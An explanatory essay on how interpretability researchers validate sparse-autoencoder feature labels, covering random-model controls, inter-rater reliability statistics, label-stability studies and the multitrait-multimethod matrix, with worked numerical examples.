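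Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The pattern was less clear in small models, and at 70 million parameters the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the general result.

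Heap's team then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. They took the texts that activated a feature most, calculated each distinct token's share pₜ of the total activation, and computed the entropy, −Σ pₜ log pₜ. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "papers" and, with base-2 logarithms, 3 for a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens.

In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties of the text. In the randomised versions it tended to stay low. But high entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, because entropy was also high throughout the noise control, where features were active on many tokens with nothing in common. The scores of individual features are more telling. In the randomised networks, features that responded to more tokens usually had worse scores. Only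 the trained network had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

### Structure that was already in the text

Consistent word embeddings help explain why an untrained network has features that are easy to label. In the re-randomised models, the embedding for "papers" may be arbitrary, but it is the same every time the word appears. Random layers transform it without necessarily making it unrecognisable, so an autoencoder can learn a unit for it. The noise control removes this consistency, and the scores fall sharply.

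Heap and colleagues use a simple model to argue that a random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose the activations are x = Dz, where z lists which properties of the text are present and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W outputs Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the properties the same and just as sparse. The team also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and left open which effect matters more. Earlier researchers had found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. This gives some support to the idea that the structure in random language models comes from language, where many meaningful things correspond to rare tokens, since a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

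In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores match because features for single tokens are the easiest to label, and pointed out that the randomised examples in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had seen something similar in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of their small model. Many of the features they found were for single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for them.

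On this view, a high score for a random network can be correct. "The word papers" may accurately describe what activates the feature, and the only mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned something about papers. I see no reason in the experiment to reject this view, but some labels in the appendix are less accurate.

 

One feature in a re-randomised model activates on "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, but its label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another activates on the single word "small", but its label covers size adjectives in general and the things they describe. The reply explains why accurate labels are possible for random networks, but it does not show that all the high-scoring labels were accurate.

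Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that methods that break down activations in isolation are likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations. Bricken and colleagues addressed part of this problem by noting that an autoencoder doesn't learn from what later layers do with the activations, so if a feature's effects on the output fit its label, that agreement has to come from the model.

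### Autoencoders with random parts

Another control keeps the trained subject model and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried three versions, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The first fixed the decoder's directions at random values. The second trained those directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. The encoder's directions largely determine which texts activate each feature.

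GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features from each autoencoder and took a detection test with 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. For one common design, the average score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the version with restricted decoder directions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The small gap between 0.90 and 0.88 is less surprising given that a detection test concerns when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and it was free to learn in the 0.88 version. The directions weren't entirely random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that point, so there was considerable room for learning. Far fewer labels did well when the encoder was randomised, so the score did depend on the encoder, as it should. The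 tests also used random negatives, which rarely catch labels that are too broad.

The experiment is stronger evidence against using label scores to show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, fully trained autoencoders still had significantly better reconstructions in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on two other tasks. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a judgment on autoencoders.

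### What each control rules out

A control is useful when the real score is clearly higher than the control's score, because that excludes one particular explanation:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-free rule | The known clues in the test's construction are enough to earn the score. | The scorer uses a clue that nobody has tried. |
| Shuffled labels | The scorer would do as well with any label. | The label is too broad, since most shuffled labels are about something else entirely. |
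| New noise for every token | The procedure gives high scores even when tokens have no consistent representation. | The pattern comes from the text and not from training. |
| Random subject model | The text and the network's architecture are enough to earn the score. | The trained model represents the property but doesn't use it. |
| Partly random autoencoder | The score is just as high without training the randomised part. | Another autoencoder would divide the activations differently. |

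The necessary controls depend on the claim. Someone who wants to find passages containing the word "papers" needs a label that scores higher than shuffled labels and explanation-free rules, and can use the feature even if a random network has one just like it. Someone who claims that training gave the model a concept of academic publishing also needs to compare the feature with those in a random network. An average over 100 features isn't enough for this, because it can hide the few features that only a trained model has. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests more specific comparisons, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained model, which can help show where in the network or when in training a pattern first appears.

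## Do raters and repeated runs agree?

A label's score can beat all of these controls and still change the next time someone measures it. Reliability is the consistency of scores when an arbitrary condition changes, such as the rater, the random choice of texts or the exact wording of the label. If a label scores 0.9 on one sample of texts and 0.5 on another, we can't learn much about the label from either score. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a scorer that ignored the label and counted the marked tokens would give the same score every time.

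### Agreement between raters

Two raters who answer yes or no will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one answer is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their own overall rate of yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

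Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 passages fits the label of a rare feature:

| | B: fits | B: doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| A: fits | 1 | 4 |
| A: doesn't fit | 4 | 91 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 passages. But each accepts only 5% of the passages, so they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them by chance. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. Of the nine passages that at least one rater accepted, both accepted only one. If each rater had accepted half of the passages, the same eight disagreements would have given a kappa of 0.84, so kappas from tests with different proportions of positives aren't comparable.

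Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does too, but it also allows for missing ratings and can weight a disagreement between 1 and 5 on a five-point scale more heavily than one between 4 and 5. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

### Agreement between scores

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features:

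ICC = σ²(between features) / [σ²(between features) + σ²(within features)]

Within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. By a common convention, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, and above 0.75 is good.

A low ICC can reflect small differences between features rather than noisy measurements. Suppose a feature's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores of different features have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025) = 0.94. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the ICC is 0.5, although each score is just as precise.

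Unreliable scores also make it harder to tell whether two measures agree. The attenuation formula gives the correlation to expect between two scores when the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two scores have reliabilities of 0.35 and 0.15, their observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.35 × 0.15) = 0.23, even if both measure the same thing. Paulo and colleagues' correlation of 0.44 between detection and simulation scores might therefore understate how much the two have in common. If each had a reliability of 0.6, the true correlation would be about 0.73. The formula fails when the errors are related, for example because both scores use the same unrepresentative texts, and the observed correlation can then exceed the limit.

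Generalizability theory deals with several sources of error at once. Suppose detection scores vary because of lasting differences between features (a variance of 0.010), chance differences in the texts used to test each feature (0.030), and scorers reacting differently to particular features (0.005). With one sample of texts and one scorer, the reliability is 0.010 / 0.045 = 0.22. Averaging over five samples of texts divides the second variance by five and raises the reliability to 0.48. Averaging over five scorers instead raises it only to 0.24, so here it would be better to spend the money on more texts.

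The theory also distinguishes between ranking features and comparing them with a fixed standard. A scorer that gives every label 0.1 less than other scorers will leave the ranking unchanged, but if only labels scoring above 0.8 are accepted, it can cause labels to be rejected that the other scorers would have passed.

### Repeating the labelling procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues carried out the most direct test of reliability for feature labels. They used autoencoders for two models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They calculated four scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) while changing one part of the procedure at a time:

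- **Corpus:** They took texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the autoencoders had been trained), C4 (ordinary web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** They made five random selections of 10 texts from the 100 that activated the feature most, with a new label each time.
- **Explainer:** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Paraphrase:** Gemini Flash reworded each label three times, and the researchers scored all four versions on the same texts.

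Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show how a different scorer would affect the results. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
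| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded a label, but a feature's score on one draw of texts barely predicted its score on the next. An estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) can fall slightly below zero when two scores for the same feature are no more alike than scores for different features. Detection scores were the most stable overall and remained reliable when the explainer changed. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in every condition, even when only the wording changed.

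Having the same model write and score the paraphrases might have made the scores look more stable than they are. The team repeated the paraphrase test for Pythia with GPT-4o mini writing the paraphrases. The ICC was 0.80 for simulation, 0.87 for detection and 0.33 for fuzzing, all close to the original values, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

Similar scores across paraphrases of a label are encouraging only if scores also fall when researchers shuffle the labels, because a scorer that ignored the label would give every paraphrase the same score.

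### Why some coefficients are so low

The values near zero for simulation partly reflect changes between draws that affected all the features together. The average simulation scores on the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Chance variation in individual features' scores should almost cancel out over the 159 or more features in each average, and it wouldn't produce the same pattern in two unrelated models. Each draw probably had something in common across features. For example, a fixed random seed might have picked the same positions in every feature's ranking of texts.

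A change that affects all features equally doesn't alter their ranking, but the version of the ICC used for draws still counts it as error. Assuming every draw covered the same features, the reliability without these shared changes, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. The shared changes therefore explain why the coefficients were negative, but the rankings were still very unreliable.

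This may be less of a problem for simulation in its original form, where OpenAI's simulator predicts a number for every token. The prompt in the paper's appendix has the scorer give one number per text. If this is the prompt that was used, each correlation depended on only a few texts, so one or two unusual ones could easily have changed it.

For detection, the features themselves differed very little. The standard deviation of Pythia's scores within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06. Each test had 10 activating texts and 10 others, so changing a single answer moved the score by 0.05, about as much as the typical difference between features. A longer test would help. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k similar measurements from the reliability r of one:

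reliability of the average = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

With r = 0.18 and five draws, this gives a reliability of 0.52. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 200 texts, so their tests were probably much more reliable, although nobody has measured them in the same way.

The narrow spread can be only part of the explanation, because Pythia's detection scores varied just as little between features when the explainer changed, yet the ICC was 0.75. The texts are probably the reason. When both explainers' labels are tested on the same 20 texts, a feature that happens to have easy texts will score well both times, and the ICC includes that luck in the lasting differences between features. The values for explainers and paraphrases therefore show how consistent the scores are on one set of texts, but not how consistent they would be on new texts.

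Fuzzing has a different problem, which is that its average scores were close to chance. They were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, while the median in Paulo and colleagues' study was 0.76 on a scale that is equivalent for yes-or-no answers. If a test barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, repeated runs can't be expected to agree much. The low coefficients are therefore good evidence against this version of fuzzing but weaker evidence against fuzzing in general.

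### When a different corpus should change the score

A low ICC across corpora may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves in different kinds of text, rather than a fault in the score. One Pythia feature received labels about bacteria and disease on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. All four labels could be accurate, because each corpus may show only part of what activates the feature, as with the BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

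Van der Ben and colleagues reply that agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general text, but the coefficients they report combine all four corpora. Changing the corpus also changes the selection of texts, and changing the selection alone made simulation scores unreliable within the Pile. To separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of the selection, researchers would need several selections from each corpus, which is the kind of design that generalizability theory recommends.

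### Which features come out on top

People often use scores to pick a few features for steering or closer study, so the team also checked whether the same features kept reaching the top ten. They measured the overlap between two lists with the Jaccard index (intersection over union). They then calculated the lift by dividing this index by the value expected for random lists, k / (2N − k), where k is the length of each list and N is the number of features. A lift of 1 means the overlap is no better than chance. With 250 features, two random top tens would share 0.4 features on average.

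Across draws, the lift for simulation was 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, so the ten best features on one draw predicted the next top ten no better than random selection would. Across paraphrases, the lift for detection was 42.87 for Pythia, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten.

A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten. For Pythia, detection had an ICC of 0.75 across explainers but a lift of only 2.56, equivalent to one shared feature. Detection scores change in steps of 0.05, so many features must have had the same score, and small changes could easily determine which of them were in the top ten.

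### Comparing autoencoder designs

The researchers claim that these choices affect scores more than the autoencoder does. To support this, they compared a standard autoencoder with two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They divided the variation in scores among the four procedural choices and the autoencoder design. The percentages used here come from the paper's appendix and differ somewhat from those in its text.

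For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. The design's share was 3% or less in every other case except detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. These shares add up to about 100% without counting differences between features, so they are not shares of all the variation in scores. They also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. Including computer code increases the corpus's share, and a more unusual autoencoder would increase the design's share.

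The team also measured differences between designs with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The largest d on Pythia was 0.44, between Matryoshka and the standard design on simulation, but the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. On Apertus, the average detection scores of 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for Matryoshka imply a d of about 0.7, which is fairly large, although the paper describes all the differences there as small.

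The claim is most convincing as a warning about comparing scores between papers. If one paper uses Wikipedia and another uses the Pile, a difference in their average scores may have nothing to do with their autoencoders. Comparisons within one paper are safer because the researchers can test every autoencoder on the same corpus with the same procedure and average over many features and several draws.

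### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers check stability before they interpret differences in scores. Researchers would repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one chosen part of the procedure (by default, the random draw). The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift for the top features is at least 2. The team also asks researchers to report the corpus, how they selected examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

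Repeating the draws is a sensible default, since it takes little effort and variation between draws caused some of the worst instability. The thresholds are more arbitrary. A lift of 2 with 250 features means that two top-ten lists share less than one feature on average, which would give little assurance to someone building a steering tool around the top ten. However, a low ICC may do little harm when comparing averages over hundreds of features. The researchers describe passing the thresholds as a minimum condition that doesn't establish validity.

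### Agreement about wording, fit and predictions

People and models can agree by writing similar labels from the same examples, rating a label's fit similarly, or using a label to make the same predictions about new texts. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. For example, two people might both rate the label "the word stop" four out of five but disagree about whether it covers "nonstop".

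Agreement in wording is the easiest kind to measure but a poor guide to the simulation score. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but scored 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the label was the same, the difference must have come from the test. Conversely, an Apertus feature received labels about headings, physical properties, the attribution of statements, and assembly code on the four corpora, yet its simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82.

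Chance agreement is also a problem when measuring how similarly labels are worded. Van der Ben's team compared labels by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which averaged 0.82 to 0.84 across corpora and about 0.95 across paraphrases. They conclude that similarity stays high even when scores vary. But the labels for another Apertus feature had a similarity of 0.81, although they described titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly code. A similarity of 0.81 can therefore mean that labels have nothing in common, just as 92% agreement in the kappa example meant very little.

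### Rating features without labels

Some disagreement may come from the labels rather than the features. The odd-one-out test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this by using no labels. Paulo and Belrose showed a person or a model five short texts with some tokens marked. Four activated the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. A feature's score is the share of intruders found, and random guessing would score 20%.

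Paulo and Belrose did the intruder-detection task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found 65% of the intruders, and 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the activation range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was somewhat less accurate, but it mostly did well and badly on the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its scores and theirs. The human scores were usually higher, which Paulo and Belrose found encouraging because it suggests that Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

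Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the four larger models. The larger models agreed slightly more closely with one another than with the humans, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91.

The correlation of 0.85 suggests that these scores were fairly reliable, since the attenuation formula would require the product of the two reliabilities to be at least 0.72 if the errors were unrelated. The number of trials probably helped, as the human scores usually used 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and Claude's used 50. The variety of features, which ranged from almost impossible to very easy, probably helped too. As in the fuzzing tests, though, the marks could have provided clues, because the code chose them at random in the intruder but not in the other texts.

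There is less evidence about agreement between people. On 40 features, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. Each feature had only three to five sets of texts. With four sets and a 65% chance of success on each, the standard error of a feature's score is about 0.24, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 could easily be due to chance. The raters were the authors, who had much more experience with autoencoder features than most people.

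### When raters are nearly always within a point

Agreement on ratings is harder to interpret. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores statistics about parts of a neural network and answers questions about them. Nine people, from beginners to experts, used a 1-to-5 scale to rate its answers about an image-generating model on qualities such as correctness and usefulness. They rated answers rather than feature labels, but studies of labels often use the same kind of scale.

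Pairs of ratings differed by at most one point 78.4% of the time, which the researchers describe as strong practical agreement. But Krippendorff's alpha was 0.021 and the ICC for a single rater was 0.066, so by these measures there was almost no agreement beyond chance. A second system, for an image classifier, gave similar results.

Chouman and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to experts being stricter than beginners. The experts' ratings averaged 3.76 and the beginners' 4.17, but this gap is too small to explain most of the disagreement. Ratings were identical in 32.1% of pairs, one point apart in 46.3% and at least two points apart in the other 21.6%, so the average squared difference was at least 0.463 × 1 + 0.216 × 4 = 1.33. A constant gap of 0.41 between an expert and a beginner would contribute only 0.41² = 0.17. The researchers also argue that the groups agreed about which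 qualities were better or worse, but Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.26 for the first system and 0.08 for the second.

Being within one point is an easy standard to meet when most ratings are high. If raters ignored the answers and chose 3, 4 or 5 at random, with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%, their average rating would be 4.05, close to the 4.01 in the study, and two raters would be within one point of each other 85% of the time. The low alpha could mean that the raters were careless, or that the answers were all about equally good. Either way, the ratings can't show which answers were better.

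Model judges also differ from people in how high they score. Claude Opus gave the first system's answers an average of 4.60, while people gave them 4.01. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers, where a model judge's scores followed the broad trends in human ratings but differed substantially in size. A threshold chosen for human ratings may therefore be too lenient for a model judge, even if the two rank labels similarly.

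### Averaging raters and choosing features

Averaging many weak ratings can produce a more reliable one. In Chouman and colleagues' study, the ICC rose from 0.066 for one rater to 0.377 for the average of all nine, about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. A study that reports only the ICC for averaged ratings can therefore make individual ratings look much more reliable than they are.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested labels by having experts make predictions from them instead of rating them. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents, and a model labelled each feature. Five medical experts then read 30 labels, each with one passage, and judged on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. The feature was active for half of the passages. The experts' average judgement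 correlated at 0.81 with the right answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, with no false positives.

This is good evidence that people can use some of these labels, but it doesn't show how well one expert would do. If the experts' judgements correlated at 0.5 with one another, a typical expert's correlation with the right answers would be about 0.63. If the experts correlated at 0.7 with one another, it would be about 0.71. Averaging improves the result more when raters make different mistakes.

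The researchers also picked the features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the 0.81 probably overstates how useful a typical label is. As expected, the average correlation was lower, at 0.44, when a model made similar predictions for a broader set of features from one of the autoencoders. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first pools 30 passages and the second averages over features. The sample was also small, so getting 27 out of 30 right is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 97%.

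Bouchacourt and Brison also compared three models that made predictions for the same features and texts. When the models used written labels, their predictions correlated at 0.49 to 0.83, depending on the models and the collection of texts. When they saw only examples of activating texts, the correlations were 0.17 to 0.56. Written labels therefore make models agree more with each other, although some of that agreement may come from shared errors.

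## Does a label fit its own feature better than others?

A label can fit another feature just as well as its own, even when people and models agree on what the label means and can predict its feature's activations from it. Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns for people and animals, such as "farmers", and another on plural nouns for objects, such as "tractors". The label "plural nouns" is true of both. If the other texts in the test contain few plural nouns, the label could score well for either feature even though it doesn't distinguish them. To detect this, researchers have to test both features together, and psychologists have had a design for this kind of test since 1959.

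### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that a test can fail by correlating with too many other tests. Their example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike compared with a test of mental alertness in 1936. Both tests had parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The social-intelligence parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with mental-alertness parts of a different type at 0.29 to 0.40. These correlations therefore gave no evidence that the test measured a separate ability.

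To look for this problem, researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and list the correlations between all the resulting scores. Every correlation belongs to one of four groups:

| Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's name | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | How consistent one measure is |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | Whether different measures of a trait converge |
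| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | Overlap between the traits, plus anything the shared method adds |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | Overlap between the traits when the method changes too |

They set four criteria. Correlations on the validity diagonal, which are between measures of the same trait by different methods, should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Each should also be higher than either measure's correlations with other traits measured by the other method. Many published tests failed this second criterion, obvious as it may seem. The third, harder criterion is that two measures of one trait should correlate more highly than measures of different traits that share a method. Finally, the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used, so if A is closer to B than to C on a questionnaire,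 it should also be closer to B in an interview.

The requirement about shared methods is hard to meet because of method variance, the part of a score that comes from how it was measured. An early example was the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, too high to be believable. In Kelley and Krey's 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the ratings' reliabilities (0.82 and 0.80). But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

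Campbell and Fiske gauge how much a method contributes to scores by comparing how strongly two traits correlate when measured by the same method and by different methods. In their invented data, traits A and B correlate at 0.51 within one method and at 0.22 across two. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference is a sign of method variance.

### A matrix for two features

For labels, the simplest version of the design uses texts in place of people. An example could use a few hundred texts and the two plural-noun features, A for people and animals and B for objects. The "traits" are the two features' concepts, which each text can contain to varying degrees. Researchers could measure each concept in three ways: the feature's highest activation in the text, a model's rating of how well the text fits the label, and a person's rating of the same fit. That gives six numbers for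 each text and 15 correlations between the measures across the texts. The correlations below are invented, and those between two measures of the same concept are in bold.

| | A, activation | B, activation | A, model | B, model | A, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, activation | 0.20 | | | | |
| A, model | **0.62** | 0.54 | | | |
| B, model | 0.52 | **0.58** | 0.70 | | |
| A, person | **0.55** | 0.33 | **0.80** | 0.50 | |
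| B, person | 0.35 | **0.50** | 0.48 | **0.78** | 0.45 |

The measures converge, with all six bold values at least 0.50. Each is also higher than the A–B correlations for the same pair of methods. Someone who had tested only feature A would have seen three good correlations (0.62, 0.55 and 0.80) and no sign of a problem.

The model's ratings for the two labels correlate at 0.70 with each other, but at 0.62 and 0.58 with the activations of the features the labels are supposed to describe. The two features' activations correlate at only 0.20, so the model's ratings overstate how much the features overlap. The model probably gives a text about farmers a high rating for both labels, which would explain why A's activations correlate at 0.52 with the ratings for B's label. The person's ratings for the two labels also overstate the overlap, but less, with a correlation of 0.45.

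Random errors in the person's ratings would lower that 0.45, through the attenuation described in the previous section, so carelessness could look like good discrimination. But carelessness can't explain why the person's ratings for A's label separate the two features better than the model's do. The person's ratings correlate at 0.55 with A's activations and 0.33 with B's, a gap of 0.22, whereas the model's correlate at 0.62 and 0.54, a gap of 0.08. Random errors would narrow the person's gap, yet it is still much wider than the model's.

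Subtracting B from A gives a more direct test. For each text, the difference in activation shows which feature is more active, and the difference in ratings shows which label the scorer thinks fits better. With all six measures on the same scale, the correlation between the two differences for the model is

(0.62 − 0.52 − 0.54 + 0.58) / √[(2 − 2 × 0.20) × (2 − 2 × 0.70)] = 0.14

The same calculation gives 0.28 for the person, so neither scorer predicts very well from the labels which feature will be more active. But the model's differences correlate at 0.74 with the person's. The two scorers largely agree about how the labels differ, and that difference doesn't match the one between the features very well. The model does blur the concepts, but replacing it with a person would solve only part of the problem. Either the labels need rewriting or both scorers misread them in the same way.

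Psychologists rarely know how closely two traits are related, but here the recorded activations show how much the features overlap on these texts. The ratings should reproduce that overlap. If A and B's activations correlated at 0.90, ratings that also correlated at 0.90 would be no cause for concern.

### Choosing the texts and the methods

The mix of texts strongly affects the numbers. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and the test contains 50 texts that activate only A, 50 that activate only B, 50 that activate both and 50 that activate neither. The correlation between A and B is 0. Adding 800 more texts that activate neither feature raises it to 0.44, although the features haven't changed. All the measures must therefore use the same texts, and anyone publishing a matrix should report how many texts of each kind they used. Texts that activate just one of the features are especially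 important because they test whether the labels distinguish the two features.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different methods (validity). The model and the person in the example read the same labels and texts, so their correlations of 0.80 and 0.78 are closer to reliability. The correlations with activations are better evidence of validity because the activations don't depend on the label.

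A scorer can give consistent verdicts and still miss a difference in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven model judges in four domains, using small edits that changed either the meaning of a text or only its style. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts steady when the style changed, but 0.319 for responding to changes in meaning. They tended to notice when a claim covered more cases, but not when it was stated with stronger commitment. The experiment didn't involve feature labels, but it suggests that a model's 0.70 in a matrix like this one is plausible.

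### Factor models

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Later researchers used factor models, which divide each score into parts. In the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, the score for trait t by method m is

xₜₘ = λₜₘTₜ + γₜₘMₘ + eₜₘ

where T is the trait, M is the effect of the method and e is error. The loadings λ and γ show how strongly the score depends on the trait and the method. Suppose every score has a trait loading of 0.7 and a method loading of 0.6, and traits A and B correlate at 0.3. With one method, the two scores will correlate at 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.6² = 0.51. With two unrelated methods, the last term disappears and the correlation is 0.15.

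In practice the model is hard to fit. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculation often fails to settle on an answer or gives an impossible one, such as a negative variance, even on data simulated from the model itself. Simpler versions are more stable, but each restricts the method effects. One assumes that the effects are unrelated, another leaves out one of them, and a third treats them as correlated errors. Experts don't agree on which version to use.

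The two-feature example is too small for the full model, which would have 16 unknowns (12 loadings, one correlation between the concepts and three between the methods) and only 15 correlations to estimate them from. With a third feature, there would be 24 unknowns and 36 correlations.

Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise that would suit labels fairly well. Researchers measure each combination of trait and method in several ways, use these repeated measures to correct the correlations for error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria on the corrected matrix. For labels, the repeated measures could be ratings from several people or ratings of several paraphrases. The approach avoids estimating separate method effects, but it needs a lot of data. The paper illustrates it with answers and test results from 18,047 school students.

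### Features as the objects

The matrix can also have features as its objects and properties of their labels as its traits. Two natural traits are a label's accuracy about inputs and its accuracy about effects. A model and a person could each rate several hundred labels on both properties. Researchers could use experiments as a third method, such as a detection test to measure accuracy about inputs and a test that amplifies the feature to measure accuracy about effects.

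This version would be good at finding halo effects. If the experiments showed little relation between the two kinds of accuracy but the model's ratings for them correlated at 0.8, the model would probably be rating something else, perhaps how fluent or specific the label sounds. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests for halo effects when models mark essays, and points out that statistics on agreement between raters are not enough to rule them out.

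Nobody appears to have published a full matrix of either kind for feature labels. Existing studies provide the two kinds of partial matrix that Campbell and Fiske found in psychology. Some measure one property by several methods, as Paulo and colleagues did when they compared detection, fuzzing and simulation scores with human ratings. Others measure several properties with one set of tools, as *FADE* does. Neither kind can separate a property from the method used to measure it. For instance, a high correlation between fuzzing and simulation scores could come from the accuracy of the labels or from something the two tests share.

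The closest related study examines what language models report about themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models answer each item of a questionnaire about their own behaviour 30 times. The answers gave scores for five traits, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency towards caution and refusal). People and a panel of three model judges then rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits. The study assessed whole models rather than internal features.

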